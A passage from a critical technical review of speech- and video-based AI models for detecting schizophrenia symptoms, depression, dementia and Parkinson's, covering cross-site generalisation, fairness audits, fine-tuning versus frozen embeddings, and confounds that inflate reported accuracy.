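| Social withdrawal | 1.43 | 1.58 | 18% | 21% |
| Lack of spontaneity | 0.86 | 0.96 | 21% | 15% |
| Mannerisms | 0.88 | 0.91 | 7% | 20% |
| Unusual thought content | 1.28 | 1.62 | 38% | 38% |

The models predicted all eight symptoms better than the overall average did, but by at most a third of a point. For five of the symptoms, predicting each patient's site average without using speech would do as well or better. This comparison slightly favours the site averages, because they include the patients being predicted.

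An embedding can easily supply this shortcut. In the study of pooled depression datasets, a linear classifier on embeddings from the same mHuBERT model could identify almost perfectly which dataset a recording came from. Unusual thought content averaged 1.27 at the Spanish site and 3.88 at the French one, so recognising French would be enough to predict a high score. Some of the differences between sites may come from the rating scales rather than the patients, because the American and Turkish sites and one Chinese group used other scales and the team converted their scores with published formulas.

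None of this proves the models relied on the site. Training on nine sites and testing on the tenth would show how much they relied on it. The results for disorganised thinking and blunted affect are the best evidence of a real signal, since the models clearly beat the site averages there. These figures are still somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the final model for each symptom by its error on the test set. That set had about 45 people, or about 32 for the five symptoms that some sites had not rated.

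### Five patients from outside the study

He and colleagues also tested the finished models on five patients from a separate study at a new site. Two spoke Spanish and three spoke Catalan, which was not in the training data. Clinicians rated the patients twice, about three months apart, but rated the last two symptoms in the table only once. The last column gives the error from guessing the average score of the 453 original patients every time.

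| Symptom | Model's error | Error from guessing the original average |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| Disorganised thinking | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Hallucinations | 3.19 | 2.31 |
| Blunted affect | 1.18 | 1.21 |
| Social withdrawal | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Lack of spontaneity | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Mannerisms | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Unusual thought content | 1.03 | 1.02 |

The paper says that the models did "surprisingly" well on these patients, apart from hallucinations. But the error was lowest for mannerisms (0.35) because all five patients scored 1. The model predicted scores between 1.2 and 1.6, whereas always predicting 1 would have given no error.

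For delusions, the model beat the average but did not distinguish between patients. Its predictions all fell between 2.6 and 3.4. It predicted 3.1 and 3.4 for a patient whom clinicians rated 5 at both visits, and 3.1 and 3.2 for one whom they rated 1 both times. For hallucinations, the clinicians gave scores from 3 to 5 and the model predicted 0.9 to 1.5, sometimes below the bottom of the scale.

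A sample of five people is too small to show that the models fail elsewhere, and it provides almost no evidence that they work. He and colleagues describe this as a preliminary check and call for larger samples.

### Another hospital, same language and same task

The clearest test at a new site is *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on 96 people in Aachen, 44 with major depression, and tested them on 39 people in Oldenburg, 20 with major depression. Both groups spoke German and recorded one positive and one negative story from their lives on a tablet in a quiet room.

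An earlier model from Aachen reached an AUC of 0.93 when the team tested it on each Aachen participant in turn. The best speech model reached 0.63 in Oldenburg. The table compares this speech model with models that used other information.

| Information given to the model | AUC in Oldenburg | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speech features | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.75 |
| Speech features, adjusted for age and education | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.74 |
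| Age, sex and education only | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| Beck Depression Inventory (questionnaire) | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.94 |
| Questionnaire and speech features | 0.83 | 0.67 to 0.95 |

The speech model did no better than age, sex and education, and adding speech to the questionnaire barely changed the AUC. It found 19 of the 20 patients but also flagged 13 of the 19 healthy people.

This study used more than 80 named measures of pauses, pitch, loudness, vocabulary and sentiment instead of embeddings, so the drop is not unique to pretrained models. In the study of pooled depression datasets, performance with handcrafted features also fell to chance when researchers held out a whole dataset.

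The drop is partly an artefact of using different models. The Aachen model was a support vector machine with ten features, while the Oldenburg model was a decision tree with 20. The tree seems to have output only yes or no, since its AUC is exactly the average of its sensitivity and specificity. A classifier that outputs graded scores might have ranked people better, although the team tried five kinds of classifier and reported the best.

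The two groups also differed in age and severity of depression, despite the shared procedure. The Aachen participants were 26 years old on average, while in Oldenburg the patients were 38 and the healthy people 42. The Oldenburg patients were less depressed, with an average questionnaire score of 16, compared with 26 in Aachen. The team suggests that the model had fitted the Aachen participants' ages and severity too closely, which would explain why it flagged so many healthy people in Oldenburg.

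Some features were higher in patients than in healthy people at one hospital, but lower at the other. One was shimmer, the variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. In the negative stories, shimmer averaged 14.7% for patients and 12.7% for healthy people in Aachen, but 14.7% for patients and 16.9% for healthy people in Oldenburg. A model that learned from the Aachen data to associate high shimmer with depression would therefore use shimmer the wrong way round in Oldenburg.

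Menne and colleagues blame the recording conditions, since the hospitals used different tablets and did not fix the distance to the microphone. But a different tablet should shift patients and healthy people in the same direction, and the patients' averages were nearly identical across hospitals. The Oldenburg controls' age may have contributed. The team adjusted for age, but this may not have removed its effect completely because the groups' ages overlapped little.

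Pauses and story length were more consistent. Across both hospitals, patients' negative stories averaged 81 seconds and healthy people's averaged 31, and patients used more than twice as many words. But in the Chinese study of short speaking tasks, depressed patients used fewer words than healthy people, so a feature that holds between two German hospitals could still reverse with a different task.

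### Other languages

*Speech and Text Foundation Models for Depression Detection* (Gómez-Zaragozá, Marín-Morales and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models on English interviews and Spanish casual conversations. Speech models had an F1 of about 0.60 on both. Text models fell from 0.70 in English to 0.45 in Spanish. Combinations of speech and text did best, with 0.75 in English and 0.69 in Spanish.

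This appears to test whether the same method works when researchers repeat it in another language, not whether an English classifier works on Spanish speakers. Language may not explain the drop for text, because the interviews and casual conversations also differ in topic.

*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* tests a classifier in a language it was not trained on. The researchers trained classifiers on frozen WavLM embeddings of English interviews, Mandarin recordings from MODMA, or both. The table shows F1 for the depressed group from logistic regression on a middle layer of a small and a large WavLM.

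| Trained on | Tested on | Small WavLM | Large WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mandarin | Mandarin | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| English | Mandarin | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Mandarin | English | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Both | English | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Both | Mandarin | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The English classifiers labelled all ten Mandarin test speakers as healthy, although five were depressed. One possible reason is that Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, which may hide the flat pitch that English models associate with depression. The datasets also differ in age, interview style and recording conditions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of language.

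Even the classifiers trained on Mandarin did poorly on these ten speakers. Labelling every segment as depressed would give an F1 of about 0.67 if all ten people contributed equally, higher than any Mandarin result in the table. The English test set has a smaller share of depressed people, so doing the same there would give an F1 of about 0.41, the same as the small WavLM trained on Mandarin.

The large WavLM did worse than the smaller one on the ten Mandarin speakers and as well or better on the English speakers, whatever the training language. This describes the table more simply than the researchers' conclusion that a larger model transfers worse across languages. When the researchers instead tested each of the 52 MODMA speakers in turn, the two models had almost the same AUC with logistic regression, about 0.70. The confidence intervals behind their conclusion are very narrow for ten people,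 probably because the researchers resampled speech segments rather than speakers.

Another method, contrastive alignment, trains a small network to place depressed English and Mandarin speakers close together and away from healthy ones. In the test on all 52 speakers, it raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.64, but a plain linear classifier reached 0.76.

Some published successes in this area are misleading. The paper criticises an earlier English–Mandarin study, which reported 81.1% accuracy on Chinese speech, for splitting its data by sample rather than by speaker. When the researchers deliberately did the same in their own pipeline, F1 on Mandarin rose from 0.63 to 0.86.

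For depression, Dong and colleagues reported weighted F1 scores above 70% for transfer between English datasets. These scores are weak evidence of generalisation, because labelling everyone as healthy scores 69% on the extended DAIC interviews. Models trained on MODMA did poorly on every other dataset. For autism, transfer between the French and Dutch recordings was so poor that the researchers left it out of their results figure.

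### How to measure fairness

A model can also work well on average and badly for one group. Suppose a model screens 20 women and 20 men for cognitive impairment, and ten of each are impaired. It flags eight of the impaired women and four of the healthy women, but only six of the impaired men and one of the healthy men.

The demographic parity ratio compares how often the model flags people in each group, whether or not they are ill. The model flags 12 of 20 women (60%) and 7 of 20 men (35%), so the ratio is 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58. With more than two groups, researchers divide the lowest rate by the highest.

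The equalised odds ratio compares how often a model flags people from different groups who have the same true condition. Among impaired people, the model flags 60% of men and 80% of women, a ratio of 0.75. Among healthy people, it flags 10% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.25. The equalised odds ratio is the smaller ratio, 0.25. A value of 1 would mean that the model flags men and women at equal rates, both among impaired people and among healthy people.

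Researchers often take 0.8 as the lowest acceptable value. This "four-fifths rule" comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats it as a warning sign if an employer hires one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. No comparable threshold exists for AI that assesses older people's health.

Demographic parity makes more sense for hiring than for diagnosis. In the second Emory study, 14 of the 29 women and 8 of the 10 men had mild cognitive impairment. A perfect classifier would therefore flag 48% of the women and 80% of the men, a ratio of 0.60, which fails the four-fifths rule.

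### The bias audit of 39 older adults

Mu and colleagues calculated both ratios for their best model on each of the eight outcomes. They compared groups by sex, age (above or below 78.9 years), education (up to 15 years, 16 years, or more) and diagnosis.

Nearly all the ratios were below 0.6. Education had the worst results, with average ratios of 0.15 for equalised odds and 0.38 for demographic parity. Mu and colleagues call the bias severe.

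The groups are so small, though, that even a fair model would usually fail. Suppose each of the three education groups has 13 people, about six of them without the condition, and the model has a 30% chance of wrongly flagging each healthy person, regardless of education. Each group would have about two false positives on average, but by chance one group may have none and another three. The ratio of the lowest to the highest false-positive rate would average about 0.34, and it would reach 0.8 in only about 7% of studies.

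Education also had three groups, while every other attribute had two, and the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest tends to fall as the number of groups grows. The comparison by sex included too few men. Only two had normal cognition, so the false-positive rate for men on that diagnosis depends on two people.

Diagnosis is a strange attribute to include in a demographic parity comparison for some outcomes, because the outcome itself differs by diagnosis. Sixteen of the 22 people with mild cognitive impairment had a Clinical Dementia Rating of 0.5, compared with 3 of the 17 others. Even a model that predicted the rating perfectly would have a demographic parity ratio of 0.24 between these groups.

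The team then tried to correct the bias by giving each group its own threshold. This made the cognitive models fairer but lowered their F1 by more than 0.15. For psychological well-being, the equalised odds ratio rose by 0.41 to 0.65, and F1 fell by as much as 0.26 to 0.36. Several models, including the one for the dementia rating, still had equalised odds ratios below 0.6.

These losses may be a poor guide to how much is lost in general by making a model fairer, because the team learned the thresholds from a validation set of about six people, two in each education group. Higher ratios are also not always better, because a model that flags everybody scores a perfect 1 on both.

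Mu and colleagues suggest two sources for the bias: the uneven make-up of the sample and prejudices that DINOv2, WavLM and LLaMA learned from internet data. They did not test the second explanation, and their results make it unlikely to be the main one. Four of the eight best models used none of these pretrained models, and in the other four the embeddings contributed little for the number of values they contain.

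Five of the eight models received age, sex and education as inputs and, unsurprisingly, flagged people with different levels of education at different rates. Repeating the audit on models that use only embeddings, and on these five models without their demographic inputs, would show where the differences come from.

The audit did not cover race, which would have been difficult with this sample. One of the trial's two sites, in Detroit, focused on African American participants, but only four of the 39 people in the analysis were African American and 34 were white. The schizophrenia study did not collect data on race or ethnicity. The only significant link it found between prediction errors and age, sex or education was that errors on social withdrawal were larger for men, but with about 45 test patients it could have missed fairly large differences.

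### Sex, age, accent and race in the pretrained models

Pretrained speech models clearly represent who is speaking, as the probes for gender, age group and dialect showed in the section on confounds. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) summarises earlier work on WavLM and a speaker-recognition model, which found that gender is the easiest attribute to predict from their embeddings, followed by accent and then age. A linear classifier is enough for gender, but age and accent often need a more flexible one.

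Embeddings might describe some people's speech less accurately than others'. This is a bigger worry than an embedding containing a person's gender, which doesn't by itself make a clinical model unfair. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) tested this by training probes to recognise individual speech sounds. Even with training data balanced between groups, the probes recognised sounds less well for some groups of speakers than for others.

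The gaps were similar in WavLM, wav2vec 2.0, Whisper and the other models, so choosing a different model would not remove them. They also appeared in versions without fine-tuning for speech recognition, so fine-tuning did not create them and, if anything, seemed to reduce them.

*Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), which is closer to mental health, fine-tuned WavLM and HuBERT to recognise emotions in acted speech and measured bias by age, race, ethnicity and sex. Both models mostly disadvantaged women, for four emotions, and the effects of race and ethnicity were small. WavLM was more biased than HuBERT for nearly every emotion, but it was also less accurate (62% against 67%), which may explain part of the difference. The results do not show how much of the bias existed before fine-tuning.

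Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct clinical evidence in *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*. They trained classifiers on wav2vec 2.0 embeddings of denoised Pitt recordings from 139 people with cognitive impairment and 90 without. The best balanced accuracy was 80.6%, well above the results with handcrafted features. But the AUC was lower for women (0.769) than for men, and lower for people aged 65 or younger (0.746) than for older people. Specificity differed by up to 18 points between the sexes and 15 points between the age groups.

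The make-up of the Pitt sample could produce such gaps even if the embeddings were equally good for everyone. Three-quarters of the impaired people were over 65, compared with 40% of the others, so knowing only whether somebody is over 65 gives an AUC of about 0.67. A classifier can use the information about age that embeddings contain to detect impairment across the whole sample, but this helps much less within a single age group. Similarly, 66% of the women were impaired, compared with 52% of the men, which could make a classifier more likely to flag healthy women.

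Gulzar and colleagues balanced the sample by impairment and sex and report that disparities persisted. They could not balance it by age, because the corpus has only 35 impaired people aged 65 or younger. Each test set holds 30% of the data, so the AUC for younger people depends on about ten impaired people at a time, and its exact value is very uncertain.

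## What fine-tuning and health-specific pretraining add

Adapting a general model to patients, a common remedy proposed for weak results from frozen models, often raises scores. However, the largest gains on diagnosis come from tests in which a model could also have improved by learning confounds.

### Three ways to adapt a model

The most thorough way is to fine-tune all the weights on labelled recordings of patients.

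Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. A transformer mostly multiplies lists of numbers by large weight matrices, and LoRA adds a change ΔW to each matrix W that it adapts. *Behind the Scenes* (2025), a study of emotion in speech, gives this change as ΔW = BA. If W is 1,024 × 1,024, A might be 8 × 1,024 and B 1,024 × 8. A compresses the 1,024 incoming numbers to eight, and B turns those eight into 1,024 corrections to W's output. W has about 1.05 million weights, while A and B together have 16,384.

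The third way is to pretrain on data closer to the clinical task, such as coughs, emotional speech or the speech of older people. If the model learns by filling in hidden stretches of sound, pretraining requires many recordings but no diagnoses. Training a probe afterwards still needs labelled patient data.

The table gives the number of weights each method trains on a speech model the size of the large WavLM. The last column divides that number by 118, the median number of participants in the 2026 voice review.

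| Method | Trained weights | Per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on 1,024 features | 1,025 | 9 |
| LoRA with eight-row matrices, four per layer, 24 layers | 1.6 million | 13,000 |
| Full fine-tuning | 317 million | 2.7 million |

These counts do not translate into a minimum number of patients, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and usually changes each one only slightly. But all three methods have enough freedom to memorise 118 labels, and the second and third have far more than enough. A small share of a large model can also be many weights. The adapter in *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), which covers videos of dementia care, has 39.8 million weights, only 0.12% of the size of its 32-billion-weight model.

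LoRA sometimes matches full fine-tuning while training far fewer weights. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) compares the two methods on non-medical tasks with a small HuBERT. For recognising the type of an utterance, such as a question or a statement, F1 was 68.0 with the frozen model, 74.8 after fine-tuning all 90 million weights, and 74.6 with LoRA on three layers (about 90,000 weights). For recognising the topic of a spoken command, accuracy was 62.7% with the frozen model, 88.6% after full fine-tuning, and 72.5% with LoRA on three layers, which is less than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

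### Frozen and adapted versions of the same model

The largest gain on new patients is in detecting Parkinson's from speech. *Towards a Generalizable Speech Marker for Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis* (Siniukov, Xing and colleagues, 2025) combined four collections of speech in Spanish, Italian and English, from between 290 and 400 people (the paper's text and table give different numbers). No speaker was in both the training and the test data. A classifier on a frozen HuBERT was correct for 62.7% of people, and a fully fine-tuned HuBERT was correct for 89.6%.

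However, the frozen model looks like a poor baseline. It flagged about half of the healthy people, and two standard classifiers using handcrafted features reached 77% and 79% on the same recordings. In SpeechDx, a probe on frozen WavLM detected Parkinson's disease with an AUC of 0.81, though in different people.

It is also unclear what the fine-tuned model learned, because every test speaker came from one of the four collections used in training. Recognising the collection would not have helped much, since the collections had similar shares of patients. A bigger worry is that, within a collection, patients' recordings may have differed from controls' in ways unrelated to illness. The five simpler methods in the comparison scored 89% to 99% on the Italian recordings but 54% to 77% on the Colombian ones. The Italian patients may have been more severely ill, but their recordings may also have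 differed from the controls' in some other way. Testing on a collection left out of training would have been better.

Yeh and colleagues found that speaker overlap between training and test data can inflate the gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was 21 points more accurate than a linear probe when speakers overlapped but less than 5 points more accurate on new speakers, and with 38 test speakers the smaller gain could be chance.

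*Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026), a study of Parkinson's speech, uses only frozen models, arguing that a fine-tuned model can exploit any cue that correlates with the label, so a good score does not show whether the model detected the disease. Frozen probes can also use confounds, but only those that the embedding already represents. Fine-tuning can strengthen a faint cue, as may have happened with the silences in the Pitt recordings.

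In the best comparison for video, fine-tuning barely changed the AUC. *Learning Cross-Joint Attention for Generalizable Video-Based Seizure Detection* (Zamzam, Medani and colleagues, 2026) used hospital videos of 14 people with epilepsy, nine for training and five for testing. Software located 14 joints, such as the wrists and knees, and cropped a small video around each. ViViT, a pretrained video model, turned each crop into an embedding, and a small trained network combined the embeddings. With ViViT frozen, the AUC was 0.921 and accuracy was 86.6%. Fine-tuning its last two layers with LoRA raised these to 0.923 and 88.9%.

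Removing the background may have mattered more than LoRA. Another video model, also adapted with LoRA but given whole frames, reached 0.868. This comparison is only suggestive because it involves five test patients and two different models. Islam and colleagues did not try fine-tuning or LoRA in their Parkinson's benchmark, so their frozen results may understate what those video models can do.

Fine-tuning a language model has added little to a good prompt. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) tested models on 71 of its 237 participants. Prompts with well-chosen solved examples reached an F1 of up to 0.81, and the best fine-tuned models reached 0.83, a difference of one or two people. Medical training did not guarantee good results. MedAlpaca, a language model tuned on medical text, had an F1 of 0.06 when the researchers fine-tuned it to write out its answer and 0.82 when they trained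 a classifier on top of it.

### Do embeddings mix too much together?

*Why Pre-trained Models Fail* (Zhang, Ahmed and Epps, 2025) offers a different explanation for weak results on depression. A speech model's embedding represents both what people say and how they say it. The paper argues that this mixture, called entanglement, makes it hard for a classifier to find a clear boundary between depressed and healthy people.

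To test this, they tried to separate the two kinds of information. For each sentence, they computed a weighted mix of a frozen speech model's layers and a separate embedding of the words. They then trained a short vector to resemble the speech and differ from the words. If s is the vector's similarity to the speech and t its similarity to the words, the error is

−log [e^(s/0.1) / (e^(s/0.1) + e^(t/0.1))]

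The error is 0.69 when s and t are both 0.5, and it falls to 0.05 when s rises to 0.8 and t stays at 0.5. This step uses no depression labels. Zhang and colleagues averaged the vectors over each interview, then tested a simple classifier on the same 35 DAIC-WOZ interviews as the 2023 depression study. The table shows F1 for five vector lengths.

| Length of the vector | WavLM | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
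|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.552 | 0.549 | 0.540 |
| 200 | 0.618 | 0.591 | 0.512 |
| 300 | 0.755 | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| 400 | 0.563 | 0.534 | 0.586 |
| 500 | 0.634 | 0.676 | 0.616 |
| Average of the five | 0.624 | 0.590 | 0.556 |
| One layer, no separation | 0.647 | 0.571 | 0.598 |

The main reported gain for WavLM is an increase in F1 from 0.647 to 0.755. An F1 of 0.647 means the classifier found 11 of the 12 depressed people in the sample of 35 and wrongly flagged 11 others. The best separated version, with an F1 of 0.769, found ten and wrongly flagged four. That would be a useful improvement if it held up.

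But it occurs at only one of the five lengths, and the researchers chose that length using the same 35 interviews they used for scoring. Averaged over the five lengths, separation did slightly worse than no separation for WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, and slightly better for HuBERT. Zhang and colleagues report that performance peaked at the length where the vector shared the least information with the words. This supports their explanation, but they tested only five lengths.

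They also claim that frozen language models beat fine-tuned ones. Without any hint in the prompt, frozen embeddings from Llama 2 did better than lightly fine-tuned versions for three of four models. The results with hints are harder to interpret because one passage describes a hint as a phrase that names the task, and another as information about whether the speaker is depressed, which would leak the answer if it were included in the prompts for the test interviews. The scores with hints, at most 0.68, are too low to suggest a full leak. Adding the best text embedding to the WavLM vector raised F1 only from 0.755 to 0.767.

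A related method did much worse under a stricter test. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech* (Li, Chng and Guan, 2025) sorted the layers of a frozen WavLM into an acoustic group and a semantic group, then trained a network to use the semantic layers to pick out relevant parts of the acoustic ones. On the usual 35 DAIC-WOZ interviews, which were also used to choose the best training stage, F1 averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups was 0.81. In cross-validation over the whole dataset, it was 0.576, with an AUC of 0.599. On the Mandarin MODMA data, F1 likewise fell from 0.82 to 0.644.

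Li and colleagues rightly present the first figures as an upper bound. In cross-validation, removing the layer-sorting step lowered F1 from 0.58 to 0.50, so separating the information probably helps a little. Entanglement may be one cause of poor results on depression, but removing it has not produced a good detector.

The mixture also affects how much adding text helps. *Layer-Aware Early Fusion of Acoustic and Linguistic Embeddings for Cognitive Status Classification* (2026) reports that text embeddings helped most when combined with the lower and middle layers of a speech model. With Whisper's last layer, which already represents much of the wording, speech alone had a higher F1 than speech and text together.

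### Models pretrained on health data

*HeAR* (2024) describes a Google model for sounds such as coughs and breathing. It was trained on 313 million two-second audio clips, about 174,000 hours and nearly twice as much as WavLM. The training used no diagnoses, so each disease requires a probe trained on labelled patients. The patient's language matters little when analysing coughs. The two-second clips seriously limit the model's use for depression or dementia, because a single pause in a patient's speech can last longer than that.

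OPERA is a similar model for breathing sounds, and SpeechDx tested it on conditions far from its training, such as aphasia and dysarthria. OPERA was not the best model on any of the eight detection tasks described earlier, not even COVID-19. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that large general-purpose speech models are currently the most robust starting point.

Siniukov and colleagues' results suggest that how closely pretraining recordings resemble the task matters more than whether they come from patients. Before fine-tuning HuBERT, they continued its pretraining on either interviews and other YouTube clips of people over 60 or phone recordings from mPower, in which people held the sound "aah". Their fine-tuning included a penalty that discouraged the model from representing which collection a recording came from. With this penalty, accuracy was 91.8% without extra pretraining, 92.0% after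 pretraining on the older speakers and 87.2% after pretraining on mPower. The 0.2-point gain is negligible. The researchers suggest that pretraining on mPower lowered accuracy because a single vowel recorded on iPhones was too unlike the words and sentences in the clinical collections.

For depression, training on emotion has better support, from the SpeechDx transfer tests and the German voice diaries described earlier.

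The boldest claims concern SLAP, a model trained to match speech with written clinical descriptions. Ando, Crabeil and colleagues (2026, *Universal speech foundation model for psychiatric assessment*) trained it on 3,415 hours of speech from more than 13,000 people with psychiatric annotations. SLAP classifies a new recording by comparing it with descriptions such as "depressed" and "healthy", so a clinic doesn't need labelled recordings from its own patients. For depression, the team reports 93% accuracy in Italian psychiatric patients, 83% in Chinese clinical samples and 70% for detecting a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. They also report that accuracy held in languages and patient groups absent from development.

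All four researchers work for and own shares in Callyope, a Paris company that develops this technology. The published abstract gives too little detail to check their results. It omits the languages in the training data, the number of people in each test and any confidence intervals. It also does not specify which disorders the annotations covered, so the model may have been trained on depression annotations even if the test patients were new to it.

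The overall result is also puzzling. Without disorder-specific training, SLAP identified 51% of conditions by a balanced measure, which the team calls a 70% improvement on existing methods. Those methods would then have scored about 30%, below the 50% that guessing gives on a yes-or-no question, so the figure must include questions with more than two answers or use a different measure. An independent test on the Italian and Chinese recordings would be valuable, particularly if it also tested the silent parts.

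### Adding handcrafted features to embeddings

Combining embeddings with handcrafted features is an alternative to adaptation that takes less compute. It helps if the two make different mistakes. If a score from each has an AUC of 0.75, the average of the two scores has an AUC of about 0.83 when their errors are independent, but only 0.76 when the errors correlate at 0.8.

The most useful measures to add to an embedding should be those that capture what pooling removes, such as pause lengths or the variability of pitch. Joining the two lists can leave the added measures with little influence, since 88 eGeMAPS features joined to a 1,024-number embedding would make up only 8% of the combined list. Training a separate classifier on each set and averaging their scores avoids this.

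Few clinical studies isolate what each type of feature adds. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-Speaker Dysarthria Detection During Awake Craniotomy* (2026) reports on detecting slurred speech in patients who were awake during brain surgery. Adding one layer of wav2vec 2.0 to conventional acoustic features improved performance by 5.4% to 5.9%, and adding three layers improved it further. But the clinicians' voices took up a different share of the recording depending on whether the patient had trouble speaking. An embedding of the whole clip reflects that share, so part of the gain may come from the clinicians' speech. Yeh and colleagues combined the handcrafted eGeMAPS features with XLS-R but did not test XLS-R alone, so their study cannot show what eGeMAPS contributed.

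*DIVINE* (Akhtar, Girish and Singh, 2026) used video and sound to tell apart people with ALS, people who had had a stroke and healthy people. TRILLsson, a frozen speech model, reached 87.6% accuracy alone, and adding handcrafted measures of facial movement lowered this to 86.2%. Adding embeddings from a vision model instead raised it to 94.7%, and a network that separated what the voice and face had in common from what was specific to each reached 98.3%. The study kept training and test participants separate but used only one dataset, so these figures don't show how the models would do at another hospital.

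### When adaptation helps

Adaptation works best when the labels are plentiful and describe the recording itself, and transcription is the clearest case. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), fine-tuning on audio cut the share of wrong words from 13.9% to 6.7% in a test with 437 speakers. In *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (2026), 262 utterances from one patient with slurred speech were enough to adapt a version of Whisper to that patient. The share of wrong characters fell from 29.5% to 13.9% with LoRA and to 11.4% with full fine-tuning.

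Each of those utterances has a label for every word, whereas a half-hour interview has one diagnosis. Confounds are also much less of a problem in transcription, because background noise such as a fan's hum does not predict which word comes next. Emotion recognition has similar advantages, with one label every few seconds. In *Behind the Scenes*, LoRA beat frozen Whisper models of every size on new speakers. The Gemini model for autism learned from clinicians' ratings of 30 behaviours in each of 400 videos, or up to 12,000 labels.

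Even with good labels, the gain from fine-tuning may not carry over to other patients. In *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025), a version of Whisper fine-tuned on stroke patients doing a naming task got 26.8% of words wrong on similar recordings and 74.6% wrong on TORGO, whose speakers have dysarthria.

Fine-tuning a model to predict a diagnosis is much riskier. With one label per person, the training data contain little information about the illness, and the model can easily learn to predict the label from a confound. A team can measure this by comparing the frozen and fine-tuned models, first on new people from its own study and then on people from a held-out site. If fine-tuning adds 20 points in the first test and nothing in the second, the model has probably learned patterns specific to the study rather than signs of the disease.
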